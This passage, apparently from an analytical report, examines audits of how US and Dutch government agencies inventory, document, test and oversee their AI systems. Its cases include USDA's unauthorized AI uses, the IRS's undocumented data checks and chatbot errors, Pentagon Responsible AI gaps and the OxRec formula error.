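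A system can also be hard to find in an inventory because it is listed under another system's entry. The IRS used a model to help select returns for research audits. Two other units later began using it to select returns that might be wrong, but the inventory had one entry for all three uses. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could judge the risks of each use. The IRS disagreed because the uses had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument because the three uses affect different sets of taxpayers. Good results in one use do not show that the model works in the others, and a high-impact use could be missed if it shares an entry with one that is not.

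To measure how much an inventory misses, the auditor needs a second, independent list. Contracts are a good place to start, since about 80% of the IRS's AI uses involved some contracting. Suppose the auditor draws 300 software contracts at random, asks the vendors and users what each product does, and finds 25 that involve AI. If the inventory includes 15 of those 25, it covers about 60% of the agency's contracted AI, with an interval of 39% to 79%. This method misses systems staff built themselves and free tools they use on their own initiative.

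The IRS had not yet searched its existing contracts for AI when GAO asked in 2025. Officials pointed out that keyword searches are unreliable because a contract may describe an AI service without using the word "AI". But an official who had tested such searches thought they were feasible, and the IRS already owned contract software with an AI search function.

The Netherlands Court of Audit also relied on self-reporting for its 2024 survey, in which 70 public bodies reported 433 AI systems. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems. The count could be too low for the same reasons as USDA's 82. The finding on risk assessments is more credible, because the bodies had no obvious reason to make themselves look careless. Without assessing a system's risks, a body cannot know whether the system belongs in a high-risk category, and it can put off the work that category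 would require.

### Controls and tests that agencies could not show

An agency may have no proof that anyone checked a system, even if the system appears in its inventory. USDA requires every information system to have an authorization to operate before it goes into use, and staff must store the security documents in a central database. USDA OIG found that 73 of the 82 AI uses had no authorization. Two of the other nine lacked documents in the database, so seven of the 82, or about 9%, had both the authorization and the documents to support it.

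The inspectors also chose eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested that they might be high-impact. The office of USDA's chief information officer had not performed or documented the required reviews to determine whether they were. Because the inspectors did not choose the eight at random, the sample cannot be used to estimate how many USDA systems are high-impact, but the missing reviews show that the process for identifying them was not working. USDA OIG attributes the shortcomings to a decision to prioritize AI adoption over security and governance controls.

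The IRS's problem was less serious. In September 2026, TIGTA published a report that Targeted News Service lists as *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026), managers and data scientists told TIGTA that they had checked the quality of the data behind the AI uses, but four of five cases had no testing documentation. The fifth had documents describing the testing procedures.

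The staff may well have done the checks, but a check has limited value if nobody documents it. Suppose a data scientist found in 2024 that 4% of income records were missing and judged this acceptable. If nobody wrote down the 4%, a successor who finds 9% missing in 2026 cannot tell that the data have become worse, and an auditor cannot ask whether 4% was a reasonable limit. The officials agreed that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority.

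The IRS also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, about seven months after the deadline. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency uses AI for hundreds of purposes and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

GAO examined how well the Department of Defense follows Responsible AI, its own programme for safe and trustworthy AI. A central office writes the guidance, and the military services and defence agencies have to carry it out with their own staff. The department's 2022 plan contains 64 lines of work, from tools to staffing. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that 29 of the 64 were unfinished in April 2026.

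GAO surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one AI use. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment. Four said their offices had not identified the operational risks. Four said that no requirements for their system matched the principles of the Responsible AI programme.

GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses and probably had more. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three out of ten would have given a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The answer is still informative about the three systems themselves, because an office probably has no monitoring metric with an owner and a schedule if the person it chose to answer questions about a system does not know whether anyone will monitor it.

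The department also had a council for resolving problems with Responsible AI, but it held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025. An auditor who confirmed that the council existed but didn't ask for its minutes would have missed this gap. Officials at four of the ten organisations told GAO that collaboration could have helped with difficulties they faced during the pause.

### Missing records and bad results

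For USDA's 73 unauthorized uses, the inspectors established that a control was missing. They did not establish that the systems were insecure or that anyone had broken into them. The table separates what auditors established in five cases from what they left open.

| Finding | What auditors established | What they did not establish |
|---|---|---|
| USDA: 73 of 82 uses without authorization | USDA ran these uses without the required approval | Whether any of them is insecure |
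| IRS: four of five cases without test documents | The IRS has no record of the checks that staff described | Whether the data are poor |
| Department of Defense: three of ten respondents unsure about monitoring | Three offices could not confirm a basic safeguard | How well the systems work |
| IRS collection chatbot: 44 of 53 search terms failed | The chatbot often failed on terms that TIGTA tried | How often it fails taxpayers, who may type other things |
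| OxRec, the Dutch reoffending tool: about 21% of input combinations in the wrong category | The program departed from its formula | How many offenders received a wrong category |

The chatbot and OxRec findings concern performance. In both cases the auditors went beyond the agency's documents, typing questions into the chatbot and recalculating OxRec's results. In the chatbot audit, TIGTA also found unreliable records. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports that TIGTA called for a process to gauge the accuracy of the chat services. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) notes that incorrect answers could lead people to file incorrect tax returns.

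Some audit findings count missing documentation and bad treatment of people together. When the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, three met all its basic requirements and six did not. Those totals don't show whether an algorithm failed because its agency hadn't documented something or because it treated people badly, so a reader has to look up which requirements each one missed. Nine algorithms are also too few to give a reliable pass rate for the whole Dutch government.

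Auditors look at records more often than at performance partly because records take less work to check. An inspector can look up 82 authorizations in one database. Testing 82 systems on 59 cases each would take 4,838 checks, and someone would first have to work out the right answer for many of them. But checking records can miss errors in the system itself. The Dutch probation service had commissioned a test of OxRec before its launch, so an auditor who asked only for test results could have passed a program that was using swapped formulas.

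None of these audits measured how often missing records go with bad results. Audit offices could find out by drawing a few dozen systems at random, half with complete records and half without, and testing how well each one performs. If the two halves performed equally well, auditors would have a good reason to spend less time checking records and more time testing systems.

Until then, a missing record should count against the agency's claim, but not as proof of harm. For example, USDA cannot cite authorizations it does not have as evidence that its AI is secure.

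### The agencies' side

Officials accepted most of the recommendations, but they had reasons for what the auditors found. One was that scrutiny should match risk. A tool that looks up old project reports needs less scrutiny than one that helps decide who gets a benefit, and an agency that treats them alike wastes money. This is a good argument for sorting systems by risk, but it does not excuse an agency that, like USDA, has not done so.

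The rules also changed while agencies were trying to follow them. Government-wide guidance required agencies to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024, so the IRS added and removed entries without changing what it was doing. In spring 2025, a new administration replaced the previous guidance on AI. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that much of the risk guidance stayed in place, so agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024.

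Criminal investigators have a fair reason to keep details of their AI tools secret. GAO proposed that the IRS describe these tools in general terms in the main inventory and keep a separate, detailed list for people cleared to see it. An auditor with the right clearance could then check the inventory against the list.

The strongest explanation is staffing. The IRS unit that supports most of the agency's AI lost 63 employees who worked on it in the first five months of 2025, about a tenth of the unit's staff. The team that oversees AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its people. It suspended its quality reviews of the inventory and accepted partial entries, because officials reasonably preferred an incomplete entry to none. A hiring freeze prevented the IRS from replacing the specialists it lost.

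By February 2026, the Pentagon office responsible for trustworthy AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO they thought the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its restructuring.

Staff shortages explain why nobody did the checks, but the systems are no safer for it. An agency could run only as many systems as it can properly check. Instead, the IRS's inventory grew from 10 uses in 2022 to 126 in 2025, and officials expected further growth after the staff cuts. Officials also told GAO that having fewer enforcement staff would mean fewer tax audits, leaving less data for training the models that select returns. Fewer audits would also make those models harder to evaluate, because audits are the main way the IRS learns whether a return was correct.

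Agencies agreed to the following remedies:

- USDA promised a checklist to identify AI in all technology purchases by 30 June 2026, a standard impact assessment for every AI use by 30 September, and updated policies and a new authorization process by 31 December.
- The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including better quality control of the inventory and a plan to fill skills gaps. It told TIGTA that it had already adopted standard procedures for checking data.
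- The Department of Defense agreed to give its council a charter and to address its staffing needs. GAO's account gives no completion date.

USDA's purchasing checklist should make the department less dependent on self-reporting, since someone would ask about AI whenever an office buys software. The checklist will not catch free tools and may miss AI that a vendor adds later through an update, though USDA's planned authorization process includes a review of existing systems for new AI.

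An agency's agreement is only a statement of intent. When USDA OIG accepted the department's plans in May, it found them adequate but did not confirm that USDA had carried them out. To close three of the four recommendations, USDA has to supply documents such as the assessment template, the new regulation, the checklist and evidence that it has reviewed its policies. It could supply all of these without testing a single system. The inspectors would learn more by asking for an example of a purchase that an official refused because of the checklist, or of a system that USDA switched off after an impact assessment.

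Earlier promises at the Department of Defense show why follow-up is necessary. GAO had recommended that the department set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department partially agreed, and in August 2024 it submitted a plan to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. In September 2025, GAO still listed the recommendation as open and had received no further information. In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI problems.
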